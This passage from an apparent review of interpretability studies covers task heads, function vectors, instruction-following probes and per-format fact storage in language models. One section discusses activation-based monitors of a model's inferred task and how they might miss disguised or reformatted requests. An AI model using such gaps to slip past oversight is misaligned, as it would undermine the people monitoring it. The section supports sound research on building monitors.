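Yang and colleagues looked for heads differently, by passing the output of a single attention head through the model's final scoring step as if it were the last activation. This ranks the vocabulary entries, and for some heads the top entries describe the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the top entries for one head in layer 16 include "cities" and "towns", both for the prompt "The capital city of Japan is" and for a prompt that only lists countries and capitals. For a prompt about who makes a certain car, the same head's top entries include "companies".

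The researchers call such components lexical task heads. They listed words that describe each of 17 tasks, such as "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms. A head matches a prompt if at least one of its ten highest-ranked tokens is on the task's list. It qualifies as a lexical task head for a style of prompt, either instructions or examples, if it matches at least 10 per cent of the prompts in that style that the model answered correctly. On average, 73 per cent of a task's lexical task heads qualified for both styles.

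The criterion is lenient and the word lists are subjective, but lists written by three other language models picked out similar heads. Chance cannot explain the overlap, because if 100 of the 1,024 heads qualified in each style, two random sets of that size would share about 10 per cent of their heads.

A more serious worry is that an instruction usually contains the task word, so a head that merely copies "capital" from the prompt would qualify without representing any task. A list of countries and their capitals doesn't contain "city" or "capital", so when a head's output translates into "cities" there, the model must have inferred the relation from the pairs. A head that qualifies with both instructions and example pairs is therefore better evidence of a task representation than one that qualifies only with instructions.

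Tasks in the same family also tend to share lexical task heads. Tasks that retrieve a fact about something, such as its country or maker, have many of these heads in common, while translation uses a largely different set. As with function vectors, a head used in two tasks usually produces a different output for each.

To test whether the heads affect the answer, Yang and colleagues recorded their average outputs on prompts that specify the task, scaled them up, and inserted them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". This recovered between 10 and 90 per cent of performance, depending on the task. Outputs recorded on instructions and on examples had similar effects. As a control, they inserted the same heads' outputs from a related task, for example from prompts that ask for Japan's currency. These did not have the same effect, so the improvement depends on what the heads output and not just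 on stimulating them.

The researchers also identified retrieval heads, whose output translates into the answer, such as "Tokyo". They propose that the lexical task heads indicate which attribute the prompt requires, and that the retrieval heads then select it from everything the model associates with Japan. When they strengthened the lexical task heads, more retrieval heads produced the right answer, and each contributed more to that answer's score. This agrees with the function vector experiments, in which the added vector also appears to trigger later processing.

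The method also works to some extent beyond one-word questions. In tasks with two steps, such as finding the capital of the country where a park lies, activating the heads for both steps recovered 12 to 50 per cent of performance. Strengthening heads whose output translates into "Python" made the model switch from JavaScript to Python in 90 per cent of cases. This control is rather crude, because the Python in the paper's printed sample consists of comments inside a JavaScript function, and stronger scaling makes the model repeat the word "Python".

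Base models also have lexical task heads. For most tasks they have fewer than the instruction-tuned versions, but the heads are largely in the same places and have similar effects. Instruction tuning seems to have extended an existing mechanism, which fits the OLMo-2 results.

### Why 4 of 20 and 73 per cent are compatible

The two overlap figures measure different things because the studies selected heads differently. Davidson and colleagues chose heads by their effect on the answer, regardless of what the output meant. Yang and colleagues used the meaning of each head's output and did not consider the effect of any single head. They found little overlap between their heads and the top 20 function vector heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

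Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested directly whether the criterion for selecting heads makes that much difference. They put seven tasks, including antonyms, synonyms and plurals, into three formats: open examples in English, open examples in another language, and multiple choice. They then gave every attention head two scores. The first was the causal score from the function vector procedure. The second measured whether the head's outputs were similar for prompts with the same task regardless of format, based on comparisons between every pair of 1,050 prompts. They summed the outputs of the heads that ranked highest on the second score to form a "concept vector".

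In Llama 3.1 8B, the heads with the greatest effect on the answer are almost completely different from those that represent the task most consistently. The top 20 heads on each measure had one in common, which is about what chance would give. The overlap was greater further down the rankings, where the top 100 on each measure had 28 in common, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

| Heads | Criterion for selection | Relation between prompt forms |
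|---|---|---|
| Function vector heads | Effect of a single head on the probability of the answer | Instructions and examples share 4 of 20 in Llama-3.1-8B |
| Concept vector heads | Similar output for the same task in every format | Selected for consistency across formats |
| Lexical task heads | Output translates into a word for the task | Instructions and examples share 73 per cent on average |

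A function vector is not necessarily the only representation of a task. Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors for the same task were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice examples. Todd and colleagues had found their vectors robust to changes of template, but those changes affected only wording and punctuation. The answer was still a word, whereas in multiple choice the model has to begin its answer with a bracket or a letter.

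An experiment with the word "salty" shows that function vectors carry the language and format of the examples they came from, as well as the task. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French, and added an antonym vector to the model. A function vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French examples made the model favour the beginnings of French antonyms. One from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, and "sweet" was not among the words that gained most. Concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whatever format they came from, but they were weaker overall and had very little effect on bare queries.

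Lexical task heads can recover up to 90 per cent of performance, yet few of them rank among the heads with the largest effect. This may be because the function vector procedure tests one head at a time. Many heads could together carry a strong signal even if each contributes too little to rank near the top. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, even the top 20 heads for examples raise the probability of the correct answer by only 1.5 percentage points each on average. Yang and colleagues inserted the outputs of all the lexical task heads at once and amplified them, which would reveal such a combined signal. But the amplified outputs may exceed anything that occurs in an ordinary prompt. The experiments therefore show that the heads' output can trigger a task, but are weaker evidence of how far the model relies on that output when it has a normal instruction.

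The best current account is therefore that a model has a task code common to instructions and examples, alongside stronger signals that also specify the form of the answer. The extent of this partial sharing probably varies between tasks, as the range from 10 to 90 per cent suggests. Yang and colleagues did not compare the attention heads they found with the concept vector heads, so it is not known whether the two methods found the same code.

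### Why wording changes the answer

Models often solve a task with one wording of a prompt and fail with another. For example, Llama-3.1-8B can be four times as accurate at giving antonyms for the same words with one prompt as with another. The work above suggests two possible explanations. Different prompts might activate different mechanisms, some of which work better, or they might activate the same mechanism to different degrees.

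Yang and colleagues argue for the second. Prompts that led to correct answers tended to activate more lexical task heads, and to activate them more strongly, than prompts that led to errors. More examples in a prompt also went with stronger activation and higher accuracy in 14 of the 17 tasks. These are correlations, and a clearer prompt could improve the answer and the heads' output independently. To test for a causal effect, the researchers took prompts that had failed, replaced the output of the lexical task heads with the average from successful prompts, and scaled it up. This repaired only some of the failures, so weak activation cannot be the only cause.

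When the signal for the task is too weak, something else, such as a strong association, determines the answer. When asked who made the Bluesmobile, the car in a well-known film, the model sometimes gave the film's title, "The Blues Brothers", instead of the manufacturer, Dodge. The car's association with the film was evidently strong enough to produce the title without a task signal supporting it.

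In other cases a second task competes with the intended one. One list of products and their makers included the pair "Hwasong-6: North Korea". North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country of origin, and the model then answered "America" for the Bluesmobile instead of naming a company. Prompts with an ambiguous pair like this activated the heads for "company" less and the heads for "country" more.

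The effect was stronger in a task where the model had to pick the even number from a pair. It was right 94 per cent of the time when the examples allowed only that rule, and never when they also fitted the rule "pick the first number". In the second case the examples supported both rules equally, so the result is hardly a malfunction. It shows that the lexical task heads reflect the rule the model has adopted, even if the person who wrote the prompt intended another.

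Davidson and colleagues see their results as one reason why it often helps to give a model both an instruction and examples, since the two activate partly different heads whose effects add up. But stronger activation of a shared mechanism would produce the same benefit, so the first explanation remains possible. One test would be to compare an instruction plus examples with a longer list of examples that activates the lexical task heads equally strongly. If the mixed prompt still did better, the separate mechanisms would have to be contributing.

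### Reading off the task a model has inferred

If a model's activations revealed which task it had inferred, a monitor could catch a misunderstanding, or a harmful request in an unusual form, before the model acted on it. Davidson and colleagues see their results as a problem for this idea, because the function vector depends on how the prompt presents the task. A monitor that compares activations with a vector derived from examples might miss the same task when it is given as an instruction, and the multiple-choice results suggest that it might also miss the task in another question format. Developers would at least have to build such a monitor from many forms of prompt and test it on forms they hadn't used to build it.

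Lexical task heads look more promising, because they respond to both styles and their output is readable. In the ambiguous prompts they also indicated the competing task, which a monitor should report. However, the method needs a list of words for every task it is meant to detect, and it may fail for tasks that have no short name. A weak signal is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the model is about to fail or that it represents the task some other way.

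Heads that echo the prompt could also cause false alarms. For example, a request to translate a sentence about capital cities contains the word "capital" without asking for one, so these heads could make it look like a geography question. Apart from deliberately ambiguous prompts, the published tests use short prompts with one clear purpose, and they mostly read the heads at the last token before a brief answer. They don't show whether the same heads would reveal a task that someone had disguised, or one that changes halfway through a long piece of work.

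## Whether following instructions is one ability or many

Function vectors and lexical task heads concern what a prompt asks for. The model must also follow the prompt's constraints as it writes, such as "use no commas" or "answer in JSON", and models often follow some constraints but not others. If following constraints were one general ability, a single direction in the model's activations might separate answers that comply from answers that don't, whatever the constraint, and training on some constraints should help with all of them. If each constraint depends on its own skill, such as counting words or keeping a formal tone, neither has to be true.

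Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, argue that following instructions involves many skills. They oppose the idea of a dedicated "instruction-following dimension", which they attribute to two earlier papers. Neither paper reports a direction that works for every kind of instruction.

### The instruction-following direction

The term "instruction-following dimension" comes from Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?* They added constraints to ordinary requests, checked whether the model's answers obeyed them, and trained a linear probe to predict this from activations before the answer began. On new requests with familiar kinds of constraint, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88. On kinds of constraint absent from its training, it scored 0.50 to 0.56, close to guessing. Heo and colleagues acknowledge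 that a single dimension covering all kinds of instruction may not exist.

Adding the direction to the model's activations raised compliance slightly, in one case from 58 to 64 per cent. The direction came from the same data used to test it, so this result doesn't show whether adding it would raise compliance with new constraints.

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, computed a separate vector for each instruction. They took the activation at the last token of a request with the instruction, subtracted the activation for the same request without it, and averaged the differences over many requests:

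*v* = average of [*h*(request + instruction) − *h*(request)].

They then scaled the vector and added it at one layer while the model was answering. Without any written instruction, four small models produced the intended format about 30 per cent of the time with the vector, compared with about 10 per cent by accident without it. At the highest strength, a vector for brevity cut one film plot from 324 words to 23.

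These vectors carry the content of particular instructions. Translated into vocabulary, the JSON vector gives "json" and opening braces. The vector for an instruction to avoid a word made that word more likely, whereas a general signal to comply would have suppressed it. The vector evidently encoded which word the instruction mentioned better than what to do with it. Stolfo and colleagues suppressed the word by subtracting the vector for including it.

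### Nine tasks and a general probe

Rocchetti and Ferrara directly compared nine tasks in three instruction-tuned models from different developers. They trained specialist probes for each task to detect whether a response satisfied the prompt, and general probes on all nine tasks together. The table gives average accuracy, where 0.5 is chance. The row of means averages the nine rows above it.

| Task | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
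|---|---|---|---|
| Number of characters | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Leaving out a word | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| JSON format | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Number of words | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Formal or informal register | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Including a word | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Toxic or non-toxic comment | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Positive or negative review | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Topic of a news text | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
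| Mean of the specialists | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| General probe | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The general probe is less accurate than the specialist probes on average, which Rocchetti and Ferrara take as a sign that the tasks share little. But its accuracy is within the specialists' range in every model, and in Llama it is more accurate than the specialists for reviews and topics. The specialists in Llama average 0.26 above chance and the general probe scores 0.22 above, or about 85 per cent as much. The corresponding figure is about 70 per cent in Gemma and about 60 per cent in Qwen.

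The averages also cover every layer and three positions: just before the response, within it, and at its end. Accuracy before the response is about 0.5. If the three positions count equally, the general probe for Llama must average (3 × 0.72 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.83 at the other two positions and the specialist probes 0.90, so the gap between them is real but modest.

None of this establishes a common direction. A linear probe can add up nine unrelated directions, as in the invented example earlier, and the averages include results from nonlinear probes, which can learn nine separate rules.

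Most probes trained on a single task did poorly on other tasks, which is better evidence for separation. Llama's topic probe was an exception, with accuracies between 0.78 and 0.87 on reviews and word exclusion. The tasks also differed in the depth at which probes could detect them. Accuracy exceeded 0.9 within the first layers for counts, JSON and word exclusion, but peaked later for topic, sentiment, toxicity and register.

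In this study, changing the task often changed the kind of text as well. The sentiment examples were product and film reviews, the topic examples were news, and the toxicity examples were online comments. A probe that failed to transfer may have failed because the kind of text was unfamiliar.

### Removing one task's information from another

To find out whether the tasks depended on common information, Rocchetti and Ferrara used iterative null-space projection. Removing a single direction is often not enough, because other directions can carry the same information. The method therefore removes them one after another:

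1. Train a linear probe on task B to separate satisfactory from unsatisfactory responses. Its weights give a direction *w*₁.
2. Subtract from every activation its component along *w*₁.
3. Train a new probe on what remains. Because *w*₁ is gone, it has to find another direction, *w*₂.
4. Remove *w*₂ as well, and continue until a new probe's accuracy on test data falls below 0.55.

The removed directions span what the method calls the row space of task B. The null space is everything at right angles to it, where a linear probe can no longer do much better than chance on B. (Ying and colleagues used a layered version of the procedure in their work on truth.)

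The researchers then projected the activations of task A onto the null space of B and scored A's original probe again:

drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 0.5).

A fall in accuracy from 0.90 to 0.70 counts as a drop of 0.5, because the probe has lost half its advantage over chance. For most pairs of tasks, removing one task's information had little effect on the other's probe. The dependencies that appeared mostly ran one way. In Llama, for instance, removing the information for sentiment or for word exclusion made the topic probe less accurate. Removing the general probe's directions hardly affected most of the specialist probes.

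Rocchetti and Ferrara call this causal evidence, but their intervention affected only the probes. They did not have the model generate text with the directions removed, so the experiment can't show what the model uses to follow instructions. A one-way dependency could also arise because the procedure removed more directions for one task than for another. Specialist probes may still work without the general directions because they rely on cues specific to their own task, even if a common signal also exists.

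### What the probes read

Rocchetti and Ferrara recorded each model's activations as it read prompts paired with responses, not as it wrote its own. The responses were a fixed set drawn from existing collections of text and from four language models, including two of the three models they studied, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. For most tasks, an unsatisfactory response was a good answer to a different version of the prompt, such as a 20-word sentence paired with a request for five words.

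A strength of this design is that the same sentence can be right after one prompt and wrong after another, so a probe has to detect whether text and prompt match rather than just recognise good texts. The JSON task is an exception, because the failed example in the paper lacks its braces and a probe could detect that from the text alone. Still, recognising whether a supplied text matches a prompt is closer to reading comprehension than to following an instruction.

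The experiment's design also undermines the paper's conclusion about timing. Probe accuracy stayed near 0.5 until the response began, then rose to between 0.85 and 0.95, peaking at the end. Rocchetti and Ferrara infer that models monitor compliance as they write and do little planning beforehand. But if a prompt asks for five words, and one copy continues with five words and another with twenty, the two inputs are identical up to the end of the prompt. Attention heads cannot use later tokens, so the activations up to that point are also identical, and no probe could predict which continuation will follow with better than chance accuracy.

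A probe trained on the model's own answers to each prompt can predict compliance in advance, as Heo and colleagues showed. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for conflicts between the system prompt, where a developer sets rules, and the user's message. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe at the last token of the prompt predicted which side would win with a balanced accuracy of 0.97. A classifier given only the constraints, their wording and which side made each demand reached 0.80, because some constraints nearly always win. Heo and colleagues' probe may have benefited from similar differences between constraints. If a model fails at word limits more often than at comma bans, a probe can predict success on new requests just by recognising the constraint, but this doesn't help with constraints absent from its training data.

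### Could there still be a common component?

An experiment by Balp-Straffon and colleagues suggests that Llama could represent different instruction conflicts in partly the same way. They trained a separate probe for each of four conflicts, such as JSON against plain text and past against present tense, and added the probes' directions to Llama's activations. At a fixed strength, no single direction raised the share of coherent answers that followed the system prompt from 13 per cent to more than 26. The average of the four raised it to 40 per cent at that strength and 53 at a higher one. As with function vectors, averaging may have kept mainly what the four directions have in common.

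However, the average includes part of each conflict's own direction, and the test used those same four conflicts, so steering with the average may have worked by slightly affecting four separate mechanisms. Leaving one conflict out of the average and then testing the steering on that conflict would help settle this. Steering had no effect in two of the eight combinations of conflict and speaker, which counts against a fully general control.

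The direction that best separated the outcomes on these conflicts worked poorly for steering, reaching only 16 per cent. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for fifty other concepts. Restricting probes to directions with a large effect on later processing improved steering by a median of 17 per cent in Llama and 118 per cent in Gemma, and the probes still detected the concepts nearly as well. Rocchetti and Ferrara's probes could therefore have missed a common component that matters for compliance.

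Of the four cases, sharing within families best fits the evidence, but only for information that probes can read. Stolfo and colleagues' interventions show that representations of particular instructions can control the output. The general probe belongs under "common but not shown to be used". It is also unclear which instructions form a family. Rocchetti and Ferrara's clustering grouped word counts with character counts and JSON in Gemma, but with toxicity, sentiment and word exclusion in Llama. The general probe did best in their largest model, which is far smaller than current frontier models. They tested only one model per developer, so we can't tell whether size is the reason.

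### A constraint the model has not seen

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, compared models' scores on two tests. IFEval, a popular test, has 25 kinds of constraint that a program can check, and their own test, IFBench, has 58 new ones. Many leading models scored above 80 per cent on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 per cent on IFBench. Some of the difference arises because the new constraints are harder, but Pyatkin and colleagues attribute most of it to overfitting.

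They then trained models by reinforcement learning on IFEval's constraints and 29 others, none of them from IFBench. Tülu-3-8B, an open model, improved from 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 28.9 to 45.9 on IFBench, so some of what it learned clearly carried over to new constraints. Because the 29 added constraints were chosen to cover basic operations such as copying and counting, reusable skills explain the IFBench gain at least as well as a general tendency to follow instructions does.

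Transfer was incomplete even within one constraint. For example, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on lower limits did worse than one trained on the range used in the test. In another experiment, leaving out all rules about capital letters or all rules about format barely reduced the IFEval score, but this is weak evidence of transfer between categories because the model had already scored 83 and 94 per cent on them before this training. Leaving out rules about length or keywords, on which it had started lower, reduced the score more. *VerIF* (2025) likewise found that training on five kinds of constraint improved scores in most of IFEval's categories, including some the training had not covered, but not on rules about language or about how an answer starts and ends.

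A model's general capability is a poor guide to how well it follows a new constraint. In May 2026, Ai2, the institute behind IFBench, published scores that ranged from 82.9 per cent for Grok 4.20 to between 54 and 59 per cent for three Claude models. Yet one of the three, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked near the top of a broad index of ability. High scores are also weaker evidence of generalisation than they were in 2025, because developers have had time to train on similar constraints.

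The best guide to how a model will handle a constraint outside its training data is its performance on trained constraints that need the same operation over the same range. Success with format rules is little reason to expect a model to keep a two-to-one ratio of statements to questions, as one IFBench constraint requires. Combining constraints adds uncertainty. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) found that as prompts listed more constraints, compliance with some kinds fell much faster than with others. Checking the model's answers is safer than relying on a compliance probe, since Heo and colleagues' probes did little better than guessing on new kinds of constraint.

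## Whether a fact is stored once or once per question format

A language model might store the fact that Paris is the capital of France once, as a database does, and use it to answer questions in any format. Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors differ between open and multiple-choice questions, but those vectors encode the task and the form of the answer, so both formats could still use the same stored fact.

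Models often answer a question correctly in one format and wrongly in another. This may be a storage problem, where the weights contain the fact only in a form that serves the first format, or an access problem, where the fact is available for both formats but the second prompt fails to retrieve it. The wrong answer looks the same either way, so behaviour alone rarely shows which problem caused it.

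### The reversal curse

An early sign of separation was the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to give A when asked about B. For example, a model may know that the band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, yet fail to say which famous band first played there (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*).

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it, two in the original direction and two in reverse. The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent when they answered without reasoning first. For encoded facts, GPT-5's recall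 was 82.9 per cent in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse. In multiple choice, reverse questions were no harder than original-direction ones for any model, and they were easier for nine. The researchers conclude that models have the association in both directions and merely fail to recall it.

The multiple-choice result doesn't show that. If Oasis is among the options, the model can start from each band and check where it first played, which requires only the forward fact. So the model may have one association that it can retrieve from "Oasis" but not from "Boardwalk". The definition of encoding is similarly inconclusive, since a fact that a model can supply only in its original passage may be stored only in a form suited to that passage.

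*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the reversal curse to word order. Using controlled training data, it found that training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly equal, and that models did not fail because they lacked an understanding of inverse relations.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined the internals of models after training them to recall facts in reverse. The training hid parts of a sentence for the model to fill in, so it sometimes had to predict the first-named entity from the second. On facts about invented celebrities, such as a director and her film, accuracy at recalling the first entity from the second was near zero after ordinary training, while an instruction-tuned Gemma-3 4B trained with hidden words reached 45 per cent. Accuracy fell to zero if the researchers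 never hid the first-named entity.

Even in the cured models, the activations for a fact and its reverse remained far apart. In Gemma, a linear probe could not distinguish the change in activations between a fact and its reverse from the change between a fact and an unrelated one. Coda-Forno and colleagues interpret this as the model storing the fact and its reverse as two separate entries. However, they recorded the activations just before the answer, when the model was about to name a film in one case and a director in the other, so the activations should differ somewhat even if both answers come from a single entry.

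### France, capital, Paris in seven formats

Elhelo and colleagues investigated whether facts are also stored separately for different question formats, which they call tasks. Each fact is a triplet of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris). They used five relations: capitals, official languages, the countries where landmarks are located, company headquarters, and the instruments that musicians play.

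| Format | Prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The capital city of France is | Paris |
| Fill in the blank | The capital city of France is ___. | Paris |
| Open question | What is the capital city of France? | Paris |
| Two-step question | What is the capital of the country that contains Bourg-la-Reine? | Paris |
| Multiple choice | What is the capital city of France: Paris, Hanoi, Brasília or Sofia? | The number next to Paris |
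| Negative multiple choice | What is NOT the capital city of France: Dublin or Paris? | The number next to Dublin |
| Verification | The capital city of France is Paris. True or false? | True |

The model has to produce the answer in the first four formats and choose or judge one in the last three. Each combination of relation and format has ten wordings, so that the results would not depend on a single phrase.

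### When a fact appears in each format

If every format draws on one entry, a fact that a model can retrieve in one format should be available in every other format in which the model is competent. Elhelo and colleagues call this co-emergence. They tested it on the training history of OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published many intermediate versions, or checkpoints. The test uses three times:

- *E*(*f*, *t*) is the first checkpoint at which the model reliably retrieves fact *f* in format *t*.
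- *E*(*f*, other) is the first checkpoint at which it retrieves *f* in any format other than *t*.
- *E*(·, *t*) is the first checkpoint at which it is competent in format *t*, meaning that it retrieves at least a quarter of all the facts in that format.

Co-emergence requires that

*E*(*f*, *t*) ≤ max(*E*(*f*, other), *E*(·, *t*)).

Retrieval counts as reliable when the average probability of the answer's first token, rescaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is certainty, exceeds 0.6. If a model can fill in "Paris" from step 80,000 of training and becomes competent at multiple choice at step 99,000, it should also choose Paris reliably by then. Not doing so until step 200,000 would count as a violation.

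The researchers examined 105 checkpoints: 100 from the main stage of pretraining, two from later pretraining stages and three from post-training. They tested 230 facts in six formats, leaving out the two-step questions, which gave 1,380 pairs of fact and format. They excluded 174 pairs because the fact had first appeared in that format, so it could not have carried over from another. They excluded another 175 because, at the step when the fact was expected to appear in the format, the model was no longer competent in that format or could no longer recall the fact in other formats. Of the remaining 1,031 pairs, 47.9 per cent violated co-emergence. The rate was 50.3 per cent in a similar test of the 32B model.

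| Format | Competent from | Facts that appeared on time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Step 70,000 | 31.9 |
| Fill in the blank | Step 70,000 | 47.4 |
| Open question | Step 85,000 | 49.7 |
| Multiple choice | Step 99,000 | 72.3 |
| Negative multiple choice | Step 868,000 | 41.9 |
| Verification | Last stage of pretraining | 65.3 |

The second exclusion favoured co-emergence because the researchers applied it only to pairs that had failed. If they had counted those 175 pairs as violations, the rate would have been about 55 per cent.

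The definition of competence, by contrast, can inflate the number of violations. A model that has only just become competent in a format may still fail on up to three quarters of the facts, and the test counts each of these that it already knows in another format as a violation. Many violations could therefore disappear as the model improves at the format. In the completion format, "The capital city of France is" can continue with "a", "known" or "home" as well as "Paris", so a model may know the fact and still give "Paris" a probability below 0.6. This may be why completion has the lowest rate. The larger model's violation rate also depends on the threshold, and fell to 33.5 per cent when retrieval required a probability of 0.8.

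A second analysis avoids these cut-offs. It models the log-probability of the correct answer as

log *P* = average + fact + format + interaction + noise.

The fact term measures how well the model knows a fact across formats, and the format term measures how well it handles a format across facts. The interaction measures how much easier or harder a particular fact is in a particular format than those two terms predict. Elhelo and colleagues reason that there should be no interaction if all formats draw on a single store. The interaction explained 4 per cent of the variance early in pretraining and 23 per cent in the final model. In the final model, the fact explained 35 per cent, the format 3 per cent and differences between wordings 39 per cent.

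But a single store can also produce an interaction on this scale. Suppose a change of format lowers the log-odds, log(*P* / (1 − *P*)), of every fact by 2. A fact with a probability of 0.98 then falls to 0.87, and one with a probability of 0.50 falls to 0.12. In log-probability, the first loses about 0.1 and the second about 1.4, so the analysis would show an interaction even though both formats use the same stored strengths. It is unclear how much of the 23 per cent arises this way. The larger share for the fact term does show that facts with a relatively high probability in one format tend to have a relatively high probability in others.

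### Searching for the components behind one fact in one format

The second half of the study looked for the same separation in the weights. Elhelo and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-2 7B and 13B and of Gemma-2 9B and 27B, the last on only two of the five relations. For each pair of fact and format they trained a mask, a list with one entry for every attention head and MLP neuron that determines whether the component stays on or goes off. The training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the mask, over 2,500 steps, to make the following sum as small as possible:

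*L* = *L*(necessary) + *L*(sufficient) + *L*(specific) + 10 · *L*(sparse).

For France's capital in open questions, the four terms have these meanings:

- Necessary: switching off the selected components should reduce the probability of "Paris" to the level of guessing, which is zero for an open question.
- Sufficient: the researchers replace "France" in the question with a placeholder such as "xx", then insert the selected components' activations from a run with the intact question. The model should answer "Paris" with its original probability.
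- Specific: neither operation should affect France's capital in other formats, or other countries' capitals in open questions.
- Sparse: every selected component adds a penalty, so the search favours small sets.

After finding a mask for the open question, the researchers searched for one for the same fact in another format. They excluded the components already used, so the masks for one fact could not overlap. They evaluated the masks on wordings and other facts held out of the search.

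The results they present as representative concern official languages in OLMo-2-7B. Switching off the components for one fact in one format reduced accuracy on that pair by 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8 per cent. Inserting the components' activations into the corrupted prompt recovered 69 to 102 per cent of the lost accuracy. (A figure above 100 means that the repaired run did slightly better than the intact one.)

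In Gemma-2-27B, the target drops ranged from 10 to 93 per cent and side effects stayed within 2 per cent. Official languages were one notable exception to the separation. The components found for fill-in-the-blank also recovered 45 per cent of the lost accuracy on open questions, so those two formats evidently have something in common.

The ban on overlap made little difference. When Elhelo and colleagues lifted it, the neurons selected for the same fact in two formats overlapped by only 5 per cent on average, where 100 per cent would mean identical sets. This is still more than ten times the overlap expected from choosing neurons at random from the same layers.

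### Cross-task entanglement

Some formats are harder to separate than others. Elhelo and colleagues measure this with an entanglement score:

Ent = ⅓ [(1 − drop on the target) + change in other facts, same format + change in the same fact, other formats].

Each quantity is a fraction of the accuracy before the intervention, and the second and third are averages. A score of 0 means that removing the components has a complete effect on the target and none elsewhere. Across three models and five relations, the average score was 0.21 for formats in which the model chooses or judges an answer and 0.11 for formats in which it produces one. Verification scored 0.25, negative multiple choice 0.24 and ordinary multiple choice 0.15.

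The score combines side effects with failure to disable the target. If a mask reduces the target by 80 per cent and the two side effects are 4 and 6 per cent, the score is (0.20 + 0.04 + 0.06) / 3 = 0.10. If the target drops by only 50 per cent and the side effects are the same, the score is 0.20. The whole difference between the two groups could therefore come from the first term, which measures failure to disable the target. The researchers attribute weak target drops to entanglement as well, because the penalty for side effects limits how much the search can remove. But the drop might also be weak because a model that has lost the fact about France can still choose Paris by ruling out Hanoi, Brasília and Sofia.

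OLMo-3's training history shows a related asymmetry. Excluding verification as a target format, facts that had appeared in a producing format co-emerged in other formats 40 to 90 per cent of the time, compared with 3 to 42 per cent for facts that had appeared in a choosing or judging format. Choosing Paris from four cities requires little more than a loose association with France, whereas answering an open question requires the model to rank "Paris" above every other continuation. A model that passes the harder test for a fact will usually pass the easier one, while the reverse is much less likely.

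We would expect this asymmetry if the formats shared a common store in which some facts are stronger than others, so it doesn't favour separate storage. But differences in difficulty cannot explain everything, because facts that had appeared in the fill-in-the-blank format co-emerged in other formats only 40 to 76 per cent of the time, even though several of those formats should be easier.

### Separate copies or separate routes?

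Elhelo and colleagues conclude that models store facts in a way that depends on the format. They address the objection that models might store each fact once and use a separate readout mechanism for each format. If so, removing a readout mechanism should harm every fact in its format, and removing a stored fact should harm that fact in every format, but their masks had neither effect. They add that a readout mechanism that works for only one fact must already encode which fact it is for, so calling it readout or storage makes no difference.

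The weakness of this argument is that the search was designed to avoid both outcomes. Removing a common entry for France and Paris would affect all the formats, which would violate the specificity requirement, so the search would tend to exclude that entry. The masks therefore show that some components matter for one fact in one format. That is enough to reject a strict database, in which every component is either a common entry or a general readout, but it doesn't show whether a common entry exists alongside those components.

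The selected neurons might, for example, carry an answer that other neurons have retrieved. Switching them off would then interrupt the route from the fact to the answer in one format. The sufficiency test would not detect this either, because a neuron in a late layer can transmit "Paris" without storing it, and inserting its activation would still restore the answer. The paper also found that models recover much of the lost accuracy if they write out their reasoning first, so the fact usually remains available by another route.

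The small overlap between masks is also weak evidence, because a search can return almost entirely different sets of parameters even when the knowledge has not changed. In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) developed the mask method that this study adapts. They ran their search three times for the same body of knowledge with different random starting points, and the resulting sets shared only about 3.7 per cent of their parameters. They masked individual weights in other models, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 5 per cent for neurons.

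The study most needs a control within one format. One could take ten wordings of the open question about France and search for components that are necessary for five of them but irrelevant to the other five. If such components existed, the same reasoning would imply a separate store for each group of wordings, and the evidence would no longer support one store per format. If the search found none, format would be a natural dividing line. It is realistic to worry that such components exist, because Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Knowledge Localization* that for some facts the relevant neurons depend on the query and no fixed set represents the fact.

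Another test would reverse the specificity requirement and look for a small set of components whose removal stops the model from correctly naming France's capital in all seven formats but doesn't affect its answers about other capitals. Finding such a set would be direct evidence that the formats share an entry for the fact. Elhelo and colleagues suggest repeating the search within a format after excluding the first set, to find out how many sufficient sets a single pair of fact and format has.

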